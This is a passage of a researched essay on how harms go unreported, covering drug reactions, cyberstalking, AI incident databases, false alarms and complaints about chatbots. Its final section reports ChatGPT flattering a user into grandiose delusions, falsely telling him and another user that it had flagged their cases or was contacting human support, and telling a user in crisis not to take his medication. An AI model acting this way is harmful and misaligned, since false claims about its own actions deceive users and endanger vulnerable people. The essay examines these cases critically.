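More recent evidence has not replaced the 94% figure, which *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention* still cited in November 2026. But the rate varies widely from place to place. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Staff at a centre that studies such reactions may be unusually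 careful to report them.

Some reactions go unreported because doctors and nurses never suspect the drug. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey of 132 health professionals, of whom 55 had never reported a reaction. Of these, 43 said they would have reported one if they had ever noticed one. That answer may be biased because it reflects well on them, but it suggests that a better form would not have helped them much.

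Reports can also increase without any change in the drugs. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, reports to the European database rose after legal changes that took effect in 2012. The increase seems to have come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions.

The 94% figure does not carry over directly to AI. Many AI harms probably go unreported more often than drug reactions do, because patients usually know which drug they took and doctors have had official reporting schemes for decades. A driverless taxi that hits someone in the street is an obvious exception. Drug regulators can still learn from the small share of reactions reported to them, because a cluster of unusual reactions may stand out even when most go unreported.

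### The CyberAngels figures

People who know that most cases go unrecorded may be tempted to supply the missing number themselves. In the late 1990s CyberAngels, a non-profit group that helped victims of online abuse, estimated that there were 63,000 internet stalkers and 474,000 victims worldwide. The Department of Justice cited the estimate in a footnote in 1999 and warned that it used "statistics from unspecified sources". A 2002 training text from the department's Office for Victims of Crime repeated both numbers and explained that they came from comparing the share of stalkers in the general population with the online population.

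The first number seems to come from a popular estimate at the time that the United States had 200,000 stalkers. In a population of 270 million, that is one person in 1,350, and one in 1,350 of 85 million internet users is 63,000. If CyberAngels did something like this, it applied an American rate to roughly the number of Americans online and called the result worldwide. It also had to assume that stalking was as common online as offline, which nobody knew.

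The 200,000 figure also had no known source. In *Cyberstalking Hype*, Koch (2000) wrote that the reporter who first published it in 1992 could not recall exactly where it came from. Koch, a journalist, blamed the press, politicians, academics and activists for inflating a rare crime into a menace.

He was right to distrust the figure, but it was probably too low. The Spokesman-Review's *1 In 12 Women Have Been Stalked* reported that the first national survey of stalking, conducted in 1995–96, led researchers to estimate that about 1 million women and 371,000 men were victims each year. That is nearly seven times 200,000. The 200,000 figure counts stalkers rather than victims, and a stalker may have more than one victim, but an average of nearly seven is unlikely.

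Koch also counted the specific cyberstalking cases in the Department of Justice's report, found six, and offered this as evidence that cyberstalking was not a serious problem. But the report's figures for the Los Angeles stalking unit imply about 120 cases in that office alone. Few victims had reported cyberstalking and few agencies had kept count, so he was justifying dismissal with a lack of data that dismissal had helped create.

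His criticism of the Cincinnati survey was better. Francis Cullen, one of the researchers, told him that the survey included only a "couple of questions" related to cyberstalking and collected no examples of threatening e-mails. It could therefore show that obsessive, frightening contact by e-mail was fairly common among students, but not how dangerous it was.

The department estimated that there were tens or even hundreds of thousands of victims, using much the same method as CyberAngels. But it took its offline rate from the national survey, explained its reasoning and called the result speculative, so readers could judge it. CyberAngels gave precise numbers without saying where they came from, which made it easy for Koch to dismiss the rest of the evidence along with them.

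### Where counts of AI incidents come from

Booth (2026) writes in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, based on figures from the AI Incident Database. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the rise partly reflected closer attention from the press. He also said that all the world's news coverage amounted to "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

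*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a harm comes to be recorded in an AI incident database. The path is much like the one from a harm to an official statistic, with extra hurdles for AI. Somebody must recognise that AI was involved, and the report must be picked up for the database and judged to fit its definition of an incident.

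Most submissions to the AI Incident Database come from a small group of people. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions it had received. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out that nearly all the articles are in English. They also warn against using the number of articles on an incident to measure public interest, because a single enthusiast may have submitted most of them.

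One editor's work can therefore change the trend. The database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 in the next three months, a 36% rise. But Atherton had searched the Kosovo press for the second batch, and both batches included older events.

The OECD monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards by early December 2026. It groups news articles within a four-day window, so a death may count twice if a lawsuit brings it back into the news months later. The OECD also notes that incidents seem to be getting more press attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

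*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that public interest in AI brings in more incident reports, while failures that have become routine may no longer make the news. It suggests that the missing reports greatly outnumber the extra ones. That seems likely, but nobody can check without an independent measure of harm.

Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, "counts track who publishes", so companies with well-developed disclosure programmes appear more often. A customer who chose the supplier with the fewest entries might be choosing the one that discloses the least. The catalogue also gives a malware campaign one record, however many victims it has.

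Slow harms are the most likely to disappear from the statistics. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the AIAAIC Repository defines an incident as a "sudden" event, which excludes damage that builds up over years. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and finds the same problem with emotional dependence on AI. Every account of these incidents came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than a child.

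Even a famous case can be hard to count. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was unclear exactly when the harm began or ended, and whether to count it as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

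Mengesha and colleagues show that incident counts can fall far short of the underlying harm. They examined how often chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using company figures, they estimated 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The estimate is based on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That rate was applied to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot, then multiplied by the share of replies that OpenAI judged undesirable. The result is probably too high, because OpenAI measured that share on conversations it considered challenging. Bad replies also do not always lead to injuries, which are mostly what the press reports.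 But even if the estimate for 2025 were a hundred times too high, there would still have been 40,000 conversations, compared with 12 entries.

The two sources also give different impressions of the trend. The database entries rose sixfold, which suggests that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. According to the estimates, though, the number of people seeking this kind of support tripled, while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. Total harm therefore rose even though the average conversation became safer. A regulator would need to know about both changes, and the 12 entries don't provide enough information to identify them.

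### AI incidents in company filings

Companies often know about failures that never reach the press, and they seldom describe even the publicised ones to investors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined 1,389 AI Incident Database entries dated 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

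| The most specific thing they found | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 |
| A resulting lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 |
| General language about that type of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. It covered both the technology and the kind of harm in just 84 of the 278 cases. Chincholikar and Chawla read the full filings for 40 of the incidents to check whether their searches had missed anything, and found no further disclosures.

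These results do not show that any company broke the law, because companies only have to tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important. One bad chatbot answer is not important by that standard for a firm the size of Alphabet. The incidents that companies disclosed mostly involved large losses or formal legal action. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its driverless taxi business, Cruise. Two of the 42 most severe incidents received a specific or legal mention, compared with four of the 215 least severe, but these numbers are too small to show whether severity made a difference.

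Allmendinger and colleagues found a similarly low rate in their larger sample. They also checked whether companies had warned investors in their filings about the general type of risk. Companies had done so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. A crash or a security breach can cost the company money, while disinformation mostly harms other people, who have no easy way to make the company pay.

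Companies later described 4 of the 307 publicised incidents to investors. Incidents that no journalist covered are missing from both numbers, so the study cannot measure how much AI harm goes unreported overall. It also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues linked to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet.

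## Which early warnings proved right and which did not

The women who complained of cyberstalking in the 1990s were right, which is one reason people still study how the police treated them. Histories of dismissal, like Barry Turner's study of disasters, have a selection bias because they leave out warnings that came to nothing. A fair test of the pattern has to include those false alarms.

### How long the law took

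The table shows how long American law took to address four harms that proved real. Nobody knows when each harm first occurred, so each period starts with an early, well-documented American case.

| Harm | Early case | First dedicated state law | Spread among the states | First federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking | 1982 | California, 1990 (8 years) | Every state by 1999 (17 years) | 1996 (14 years) |
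| Cyberstalking | 1994 | California, 1998 (4 years) | At least 22 states by mid-2000 (6 years) | 2000 (6 years) |
| NCII | 1980 | New Jersey, 2004 (24 years) | 41 states and Washington, DC, by 2019 (39 years) | 2022 for lawsuits, 2025 for crimes (42 and 45 years) |
| Sexual deepfakes | 2017 | Virginia, 2019 (2 years) | Most states by 2025 (8 years) | 2025 (8 years) |

In a 1980 case, *Hustler* magazine printed nude photographs of a Texas woman that a neighbour had stolen. In 1982 a stranger tracked down the actress Theresa Saldana and stabbed her outside her home. In 1994 Michigan prosecutors used a general stalking law to charge a man with stalking a woman by e-mail. In late 2017 a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of actresses.

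The choice of starting date can make the law look slow or quick. California passed its stalking law one year after an obsessed fan murdered another actress, Rebecca Schaeffer, but men had been following and threatening women who left them for far longer than eight years. If the count for NCII starts in about 2000, when pictures of former girlfriends were circulating in online groups, New Jersey took four years rather than 24.

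Delay hurt victims. Nextgov's *E-lusive* reported in 2000 on a Phoenix man who had placed online personal ads giving his former girlfriend's home and work addresses. Within two weeks, more than three dozen men turned up expecting sex. Arizona's cyberstalking law was not yet in force, so prosecutors charged him with using another person's identity, and he got ten days in jail. Gary Dellapenta, the Los Angeles security guard who had done much the same to a California woman, got six years. Dellapenta had also admitted soliciting sexual assault, which explains some of the difference. But even in his case, investigators needed weeks to get search warrants because his e-mail provider was in Oregon, which had no cyberstalking law.

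All four harms in the table eventually led to a law. The table cannot include a harm that people have reported for 40 years without getting a law, because that harm has no end date. Leaving out such cases makes recognition look more certain than it is.

### What came before recognition

Accounts of how these harms came to be recognised usually credit a good name, organised victims, statistics, a famous victim or a lawsuit. Statistics are the weakest of these explanations. The first national survey of stalking began five years after California passed its stalking law. Several states had explicitly covered electronic stalking before national figures on it existed. The first well-known count of deepfake videos appeared a few months after Virginia acted. Legislators seem to have acted in response to individual cases.

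Early victims were often famous. Schaeffer's murder preceded California's stalking law, and the earliest deepfakes showed film stars. In 2014 a hacker published more than 500 private images of female celebrities, and the actress Jennifer Lawrence called it a "sexual violation". But New Jersey had passed its law on such images ten years earlier, and the victim in the best-known cyberstalking case was a private citizen, so institutions can't have needed a famous victim to act.

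The argument that organised victims can get institutions to act rests mostly on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Only three states had made NCII a crime when Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who worked with Holly Jacobs's Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, wrote her first model law. By 2019, 41 had. Citron and Penney give Franks much of the credit, although Citron sat on the initiative's board. The timing supports them, but the celebrity photo hack and the prosecution of a website owner who charged women hundreds of dollars to take their pictures down happened in the same years. The dates alone cannot show which of these persuaded legislators. Comparing states might, if campaigners lobbied in some of them years earlier than in others.

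Court cases have a mixed record of getting institutions to act on harms. Citron and Penney argue that rulings in the 1970s and 1980s established workplace harassment as discrimination rather than a triviality, and that class actions made police treat domestic violence as a crime. The failed prosecution of Ian Barber in 2014 exposed a clear gap in New York's law, but the state did not pass a law on nonconsensual intimate imagery until 2019.

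An older law that legislators could amend may have mattered more than any of these. California added electronic messages to its stalking law, and Virginia extended its law on real pictures to cover faked ones. These two cases have the shortest lags in the table. But all four cases are American, and in all four the harm was recognized. To show that a name or a campaign causes recognition, a researcher would also need to study harms that had both and were not recognized.

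### Would a harassment law silence people?

Opponents of harassment laws often argue, as Justice Kagan did about threats, that punishing speech has a chilling effect on lawful speakers. In March 2015 Penney tested this by surveying about 1,200 American internet users online. He asked them to imagine a new law with tough civil and criminal penalties for posting material intended to harass or intimidate someone. He then asked whether the law would make them more or less likely to do various things online.

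Women answered more favourably than men on three of the four measures: spending time online, sharing things they had made and contributing to social networks. On the fourth, speaking or writing about "certain topics", the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Citron and Penney conclude that such a law would encourage women to express themselves.

The overall figures are less reassuring than they seem because Citron and Penney combine the people who expected no effect with those who expected to do more.

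| Activity | No effect, or more likely | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Spending time online | 87% | 13% |
| Sharing their own work | 67% | 33% |
| Speaking about certain topics | 62% | 38% |
| Contributing to social networks | 56% | 44% |

The remaining 44% presumably expected to do less, which is too large a share to call little evidence of a chilling effect. Respondents who worried about what the law would mean for privacy were especially likely to expect to hold back. The comparison with men also doesn't show that women would speak more than before, since women might only expect to cut back less than men.

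The survey also described a hypothetical law, so it measured what people thought they would do. States passed actual NCII laws in different years, so a researcher could now run a better test by checking whether women in each state became more active online after its law passed.

### The 1995 study of online pornography

A study of online pornography by Martin Rimm, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, caused one of the best-known false alarms of the early web. *Time* magazine put the study on its cover in the summer of 1995. According to the Associated Press's *Internet Porn Survey Debated* (1995), Rimm found that 83.5% of the pictures posted in a typical week to Usenet, a large set of internet discussion groups, were pornographic. Senator Charles Grassley then told the Senate that 83.5% of 900,000 images, "all on the Internet", were pornographic.

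Grassley had mixed up two sets of data. The 83.5% came from Usenet, but most of Rimm's material came from 68 adult bulletin boards, private services that checked customers' ages and charged for each picture. Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, compared generalizing from these boards to judging all print by the adult bookshops of Times Square. Pornographic picture files made up 3% of messages on Usenet. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University put these files at less than 0.5% of all internet traffic.

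*Time* could have caught the problem. *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes* reports that Hoffman told the writer, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, about her doubts while he was working on the story, and that he left them out. Elmer-DeWitt told the Associated Press that he had also cut a sentence separating the bulletin boards from the internet because it was clunky. Three weeks after the cover story, *Time* described the study as "purportedly by a team of researchers".

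The campaign for the law that people associate with the study was already winning before the cover story appeared. The Senate had attached internet rules to a telecommunications bill in June, and Rimm's figures then gave supporters a new argument. The rules became part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the Act's broad bans on "indecent" and "patently offensive" material because they restricted too much lawful speech between adults.

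Section 230 was the one part of the Act that survived. It was a version of a rival bill, proposed that same summer by two congressmen who wanted to keep the government from regulating the internet. Section 230 left Kenneth Zeran with no claim against AOL, and it may be the most lasting result of the alarm over pornography.

Rimm's critics were right about the numbers, and the claim that pornography dominated the internet was false. But there was pornography online, and children could find it. Rejecting the whole concern because of a bad statistic would have repeated Koch's mistake with cyberstalking.

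### Technology panics

Adults have worried about children and new media many times. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared the habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and restrictions on comics followed. Delinquency continued, and later critics blamed television and then video games.

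Orben, a psychologist, describes a cycle with four stages. People worry about a technology that children have taken up quickly. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry, and ask scientists for answers instead of acting on harder problems such as inequality. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether the new device harms all children. By the time they ask better questions, about which children and which content, a newer technology has appeared and the cycle restarts.

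This is a good reason to distrust broad claims that a medium is ruining a generation, but it doesn't show that every such claim is false. By Orben's account, society usually moved on before the evidence settled the question, so the fact that people stopped worrying about radio doesn't mean they had found it harmless.

Preston's examples also concern effects that nobody can observe directly in one child, since a nervous child who listens to crime dramas might have been nervous anyway. A woman whose former boyfriend has posted her address can show what he did without a theory of media effects. Reports about AI include both kinds of claim. The claim that chatbots make teenagers lonely is like Preston's, but a complaint about a faked nude picture can be checked in the individual case.

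Orben does not think such worries should be ignored. According to the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias, who had earlier studied harassment reports on Twitter, later argued that research on digital harm moves too slowly for governments to hold companies to account. Slow research can delay true warnings as well as reassurances.

### Toyota and unintended acceleration

Thousands of people can also report a real event and be wrong about its cause. In August 2009, a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing an off-duty police officer and three members of his family. A floor mat of the wrong size had trapped the accelerator. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles, first over floor mats and then over pedals that could stick. Complaints of unintended acceleration surged, and many people suspected the electronic throttle.

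The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, asked NASA engineers to look for electronic faults that could make Toyotas accelerate dangerously. In February 2011, after ten months, the engineers reported finding none. The regulator also read the data recorders of 58 crashed Toyotas. In more than half, the driver had never pressed the brake, which suggests that many had pressed the accelerator by mistake. The regulator thought publicity explained most of the timing and volume of the complaints.

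The drivers were partly right, though. The floor mats and sticking pedals were real defects, and in 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the public about them. The NASA engineers had cautioned that failing to find an electronic fault did not prove there was none. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert described flaws in the throttle's code.

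The surge in complaints justified an investigation but was a poor guide to what investigators would find. Drivers could reliably report that the car had sped up, but not why. Many had also heard the same news, so the regulator could not treat each new complaint as independent evidence. Similarly, people who complain about an AI system can keep a copy of what it wrote, but they usually can't tell whether the model, its instructions or their own earlier messages produced it.

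### Counting the false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms, since individual cases cannot show how common they are. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, they collected 88 cases in which critics said governments had overreacted to a health or environmental risk, and checked each against the scientific evidence.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
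|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulators acted on a false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

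Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their figures support a narrower claim. They started from complaints of over-regulation, most of which came from a handful of authors, so four in 88 is how often those critics were right by Hansen and Tickner's standards, not how often warnings are false. Excluding the 32 unsettled cases and the three mixed categories, 28 warnings were true and four, or one in eight, were false.

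The definition also excludes the false alarm that many people would name first, the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, but vaccination in the UK fell. Hansen and Tickner do not count this as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine, but it was one for an official deciding whether to believe a report. The scare also had organised parents, lawsuits and enormous publicity, much the same things that preceded recognition of NCII, which shows that they can make people listen to a warning even when it is false.

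In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of Hansen and Tickner's review for calling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He objected, for example, that it treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes and cautious regulatory assumptions as facts. The test does look uneven, because Hansen and Tickner required high confidence that a risk did not exist before calling an alarm false, while a hazard and some exposure to it could be enough to call the risk real. They accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

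The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better starting list, 31 controversial health warnings from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had catalogued in the 1970s. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he checked how each had turned out and found that 18 were valid and 13, or about 42%, were false. Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often true than those from officials or campaigners. The amount of hype a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true.

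Mazur's figures should not be used to doubt a stalking victim merely because she isn't a scientist. She can observe the harm directly, as the parents of the nine-year-old girl did when they heard the telephone ringing, whereas a campaigner cannot see whether a weedkiller causes cancer. The 31 warnings Mazur studied had also all become public controversies, so they are weak evidence of how often private complaints are true.

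The swine flu case helps show how a false alarm can cause harm. In January 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people.

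Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible on what scientists knew at the time. But one member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, and the minutes show no real discussion of the idea. His colleagues may have been right that distributing it then would have taken too long. Even so, the injuries came from the vaccination programme, not from recording and investigating the Fort Dix cases.

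### When recognition goes too far

A warning can be true and still lead to bad law. *Taming the Wild West* (Ross, 2016) reviews Citron's *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace* and Amy Adele Hasinoff's *Sexting Panic*, which argues that adults overreacted to teenagers sending each other sexual pictures. Ross sums up Citron's message as "take notice!" and Hasinoff's as "calm down".

Hasinoff is concerned that schools, police and legislators failed to distinguish between a girl who chose to send a picture of herself and a boy who shared it without asking. Some prosecutors used child pornography laws against the teenagers those laws are meant to protect. In 2012 an Ohio appeals court upheld a delinquency finding against a 13-year-old girl over a message she had sent to another minor. Schools often punished the girl who took the picture rather than the pupils who shared it. Some parents went to the police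 because they disliked their child's choice of partner.

Ross thinks Hasinoff overstates parts of her case. Vermont, one of Hasinoff's main examples, reduced the offence to a misdemeanour, kept teenagers off the sex offender register and spared them for a first offence. But Ross shares the worry about loosely drafted laws. In 2014 New York's highest court struck down a criminal cyberbullying law because it covered too much speech that was merely annoying or embarrassing.

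Citron and Hasinoff disagree less than their titles suggest, because both would make the law depend on consent. The charges against Barber did not depend on consent, and neither did a child pornography law that could be used against the girl in Ohio. A law based on consent could have covered Barber's conduct without covering hers.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raises a related objection in The Nation's *Haterz Gonna Hate?*. She fears that treating mild and severe abuse alike could make it harder for women in serious danger to get help. A former student had been sending her obscene and sometimes threatening e-mails for almost three years. She worked out where he might be dangerous, stopped giving public lectures in his city and otherwise got on with her life.

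Nussbaum admits that she is lucky, because she has a secure job and a reputation her harasser cannot damage. She had also read his messages for years and knew that he had no money to travel. A police officer who sees a single e-mail knows none of this. Her argument is a good reason to ask each victim about danger, but not a good reason to dismiss milder cases without hearing them.

### What an old dismissal says about a new report

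Dismissal by officials is evidence that a warning is true only if officials dismiss a larger share of true reports than of false ones. People who defend a new warning by pointing out that officials once laughed at cyberstalking too are assuming this. Suppose an office receives 100 reports, 60 of them true, which is close to the share in Mazur's list. The staff investigate none of them and dismiss three quarters at random. They dismiss 45 true reports and 30 false ones, so 60% of the dismissed reports are true, the same share as among all 100, and dismissal is not evidence for or against a report.

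Staff do not choose at random which reports to dismiss. The Post Office may have fought true complaints hardest, because it had the most to lose from them, while an experienced officer may be good at spotting a hoax. We cannot tell from the historical record which effect is stronger, because it contains few of the false reports that officials turned away.

The record is more useful for judging the reasons officials give for refusing to act on a complaint, such as the Post Office's claim that nobody else had complained. A bad reason discredits the refusal, but the complaint may still be wrong.

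How much checking a report needs depends on what the person making it could observe. A woman with a folder of threatening e-mails has already supplied most of the evidence. A father who believes a chatbot has made his son withdrawn has seen the change but not its cause, so he may need a researcher to look for the cause as well as a sympathetic official.

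## How reports of AI-caused harm have been received

Enough people have now reported harm from AI to test whether institutions are dismissing these reports as they dismissed earlier ones. The history of cyberstalking, intimate images and Horizon suggests four predictions, any of which could be wrong.

| Prediction | Earlier case | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions tell affected people that the fault is theirs | Police told stalking victims to leave Facebook | Staff look first for a fault in the product |
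| Companies act faster for an established legal claimant than for someone whose dignity or mental health has suffered | X removed pictures reported under copyright law and ignored reports of non-consensual nudity | Both kinds of complaint get an equally quick remedy |
| Staff misfile or fail to count a harm that has no category | Benefits officials had no category for Carmita Wood's reason for quitting | Whoever receives the first reports files them correctly |
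| Institutions act only after somebody names the harm, sues or publishes figures | Employers did little about sexual harassment until women named it and sued | A private complaint is enough |

The available evidence is biased toward the last prediction. A company that quietly fixes a problem after one complaint seldom makes the news, so the cases available for study are mostly ones that needed publicity.

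### Complaints about chatbots and delusions

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. According to Michigan Public (2026), the discussion moved on to the nature of reality, and ChatGPT eventually told Brooks that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. Brooks protested that he hadn't even graduated from high school, but ChatGPT answered this objection.

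Brooks spent 300 hours talking with a chatbot over about three weeks, or about 14 hours a day. He had no history of mental illness, but he came to believe that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. He stopped believing this with help from a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini.

*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the case, found that most of the replies were generic or irrelevant. Staff gave Brooks advice on personalisation settings and did not pass his case to the company's Trust & Safety team. That advice implied that he could solve the problem himself by using the product differently, much as police had told women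 to switch off their Facebook accounts.

Brooks also had reason to think he had already reported the problem through ChatGPT. The chatbot told him that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that OpenAI's staff would review the conversation as a serious incident, but it could not submit flags or start a review.

The FTC had received a complaint about the same fault a month earlier. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* draws on 93 complaints about ChatGPT made to the agency over a year. In one, from April 2025, a chronically ill user in Pennsylvania described waiting for help because ChatGPT falsely claimed to be contacting human support every hour. In March, a mother in Utah had complained that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication. She had not complained to OpenAI because she could not find a phone number.

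The FTC keeps consumer complaints, including those about AI, in a database it uses to choose investigations and spot fraud trends. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* found about 200 complaints there about major AI companies, many about poor service or usage limits. The agency does not reply to each complaint, and its spokesperson did not say whether it was using the complaints to investigate any AI company.

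Some of the complaints would puzzle any official who read them. A user in North Carolina wrote that OpenAI "stole my soulprint" and used it to update ChatGPT. That cannot be literally true, and an official could reasonably reject it as a claim of theft. But the user ends by describing struggling and feeling very alone, so the complaint may be good evidence of a harm other than the alleged theft. Police did not have this difficulty with stalking victims, who could usually describe accurately what their stalkers had done.

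Gizmodo also reported that the American Psychological Association met the FTC in February 2025 to urge action on chatbots that people used as unlicensed therapists. In September the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protect children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions. A response within seven months is quick by the standards of the 1990s. However, the inquiry concerned minors, while most of the complainants in Gizmodo's selection who gave an age were over 30.

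### OpenAI's figures

Until late 2025, companies mostly offered figures on how people used chatbots rather than on how many were harmed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that, according to Anthropic, only 3% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were emotional or therapeutic. OpenAI had likewise found that such use was rare even among heavy users. But a small share of several hundred million users can still be a lot of people.

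OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates how many people showed signs of serious distress. It treats psychosis and mania separately from suicidal planning, though one person can appear in both groups. The table converts its percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently claimed.

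| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI's estimates don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many of the people counted would have been ill without a chatbot. According to the World Health Organization, about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, while OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania is about one user in 1,400. OpenAI warned that conversations of this kind are so rare that small changes in how it detects them can alter the estimates a lot.

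Even so, formal complaints appear to reveal very little of the harm. If ChatGPT had made matters worse for one in 100 of the 560,000, it would have affected 5,600 people in a single week. The FTC had received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in a year, some of them about cancelling a subscription.

OpenAI also reported that it had improved the product. In its automated tests on deliberately difficult mental health conversations, the new version of GPT-5 scored 92% for compliance with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, compared with 27% for the previous version. Clinicians found a smaller improvement over the older GPT-4o, with the new model giving 39% fewer undesirable answers. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the subjects they rated, so any score depends partly on who is judging.

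The 27% is the more revealing number because OpenAI released the earlier version of GPT-5 in August 2025, about three months after Brooks's conversation. It suggests that his complaints had not led to a thorough fix, although the test was meant to be hard and does not show how often ordinary conversations went wrong.

Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, discusses an article in which Adler criticised AI companies for tending to publish figures that make them look good. The improvement figures fit that description, but the 0.07% estimate fits it less well, because it gave critics a number they could not have calculated themselves.

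### The term "AI psychosis"

By the time OpenAI published its estimates, the press was calling cases like Brooks's "AI psychosis". 404 Media describes David, whose friend believed grandiose things ChatGPT had told him. David had no way to describe what was happening until he heard other people talk about "AI psychosis". Like the term "sexual harassment", the name helped people recognise that others had the same problem. Michigan Public reports that affected people, including Brooks, now run a support group.

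Doctors are warier of the term "AI psychosis." The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* explains that it is not a clinical diagnosis, and that people use it both for delusions that develop during heavy chatbot use and for existing delusions that deepen. The two uses imply different causes. A person in the second group was already ill, and the chatbot may have made the illness worse or only given it a subject. The word "psychosis" may also be too strong for someone who held one false belief for three weeks and then gave it up.

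A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argued that it was far too early to add chatbot-related diagnoses to the psychiatric manuals, because there were very few systematic studies. That caution is sensible for a manual that doctors use to decide on treatment. A complaints desk needs much less certainty, and could file reports under a neutral heading such as "delusional beliefs during chatbot use" without deciding what caused the beliefs.

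The same distinction applies to a counsellor's comment to The Philadelphia Inquirer that "one or two or five cases" were not enough to establish a link. Five cases cannot show how often chatbots contribute to delusions, but they can be reason enough to look for more. The radiologist John Caffey reported only six injured infants in 1946, and doctors who had taken those cases seriously could have started looking for others.

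At least one public record did have a suitable category. The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) lists Brooks's case as an AI incident involving psychological harm. The entry dates from August 2025, when newspapers covered the story. Brooks had already told OpenAI's support staff, who treated his report as a question about settings.

### The lawsuits

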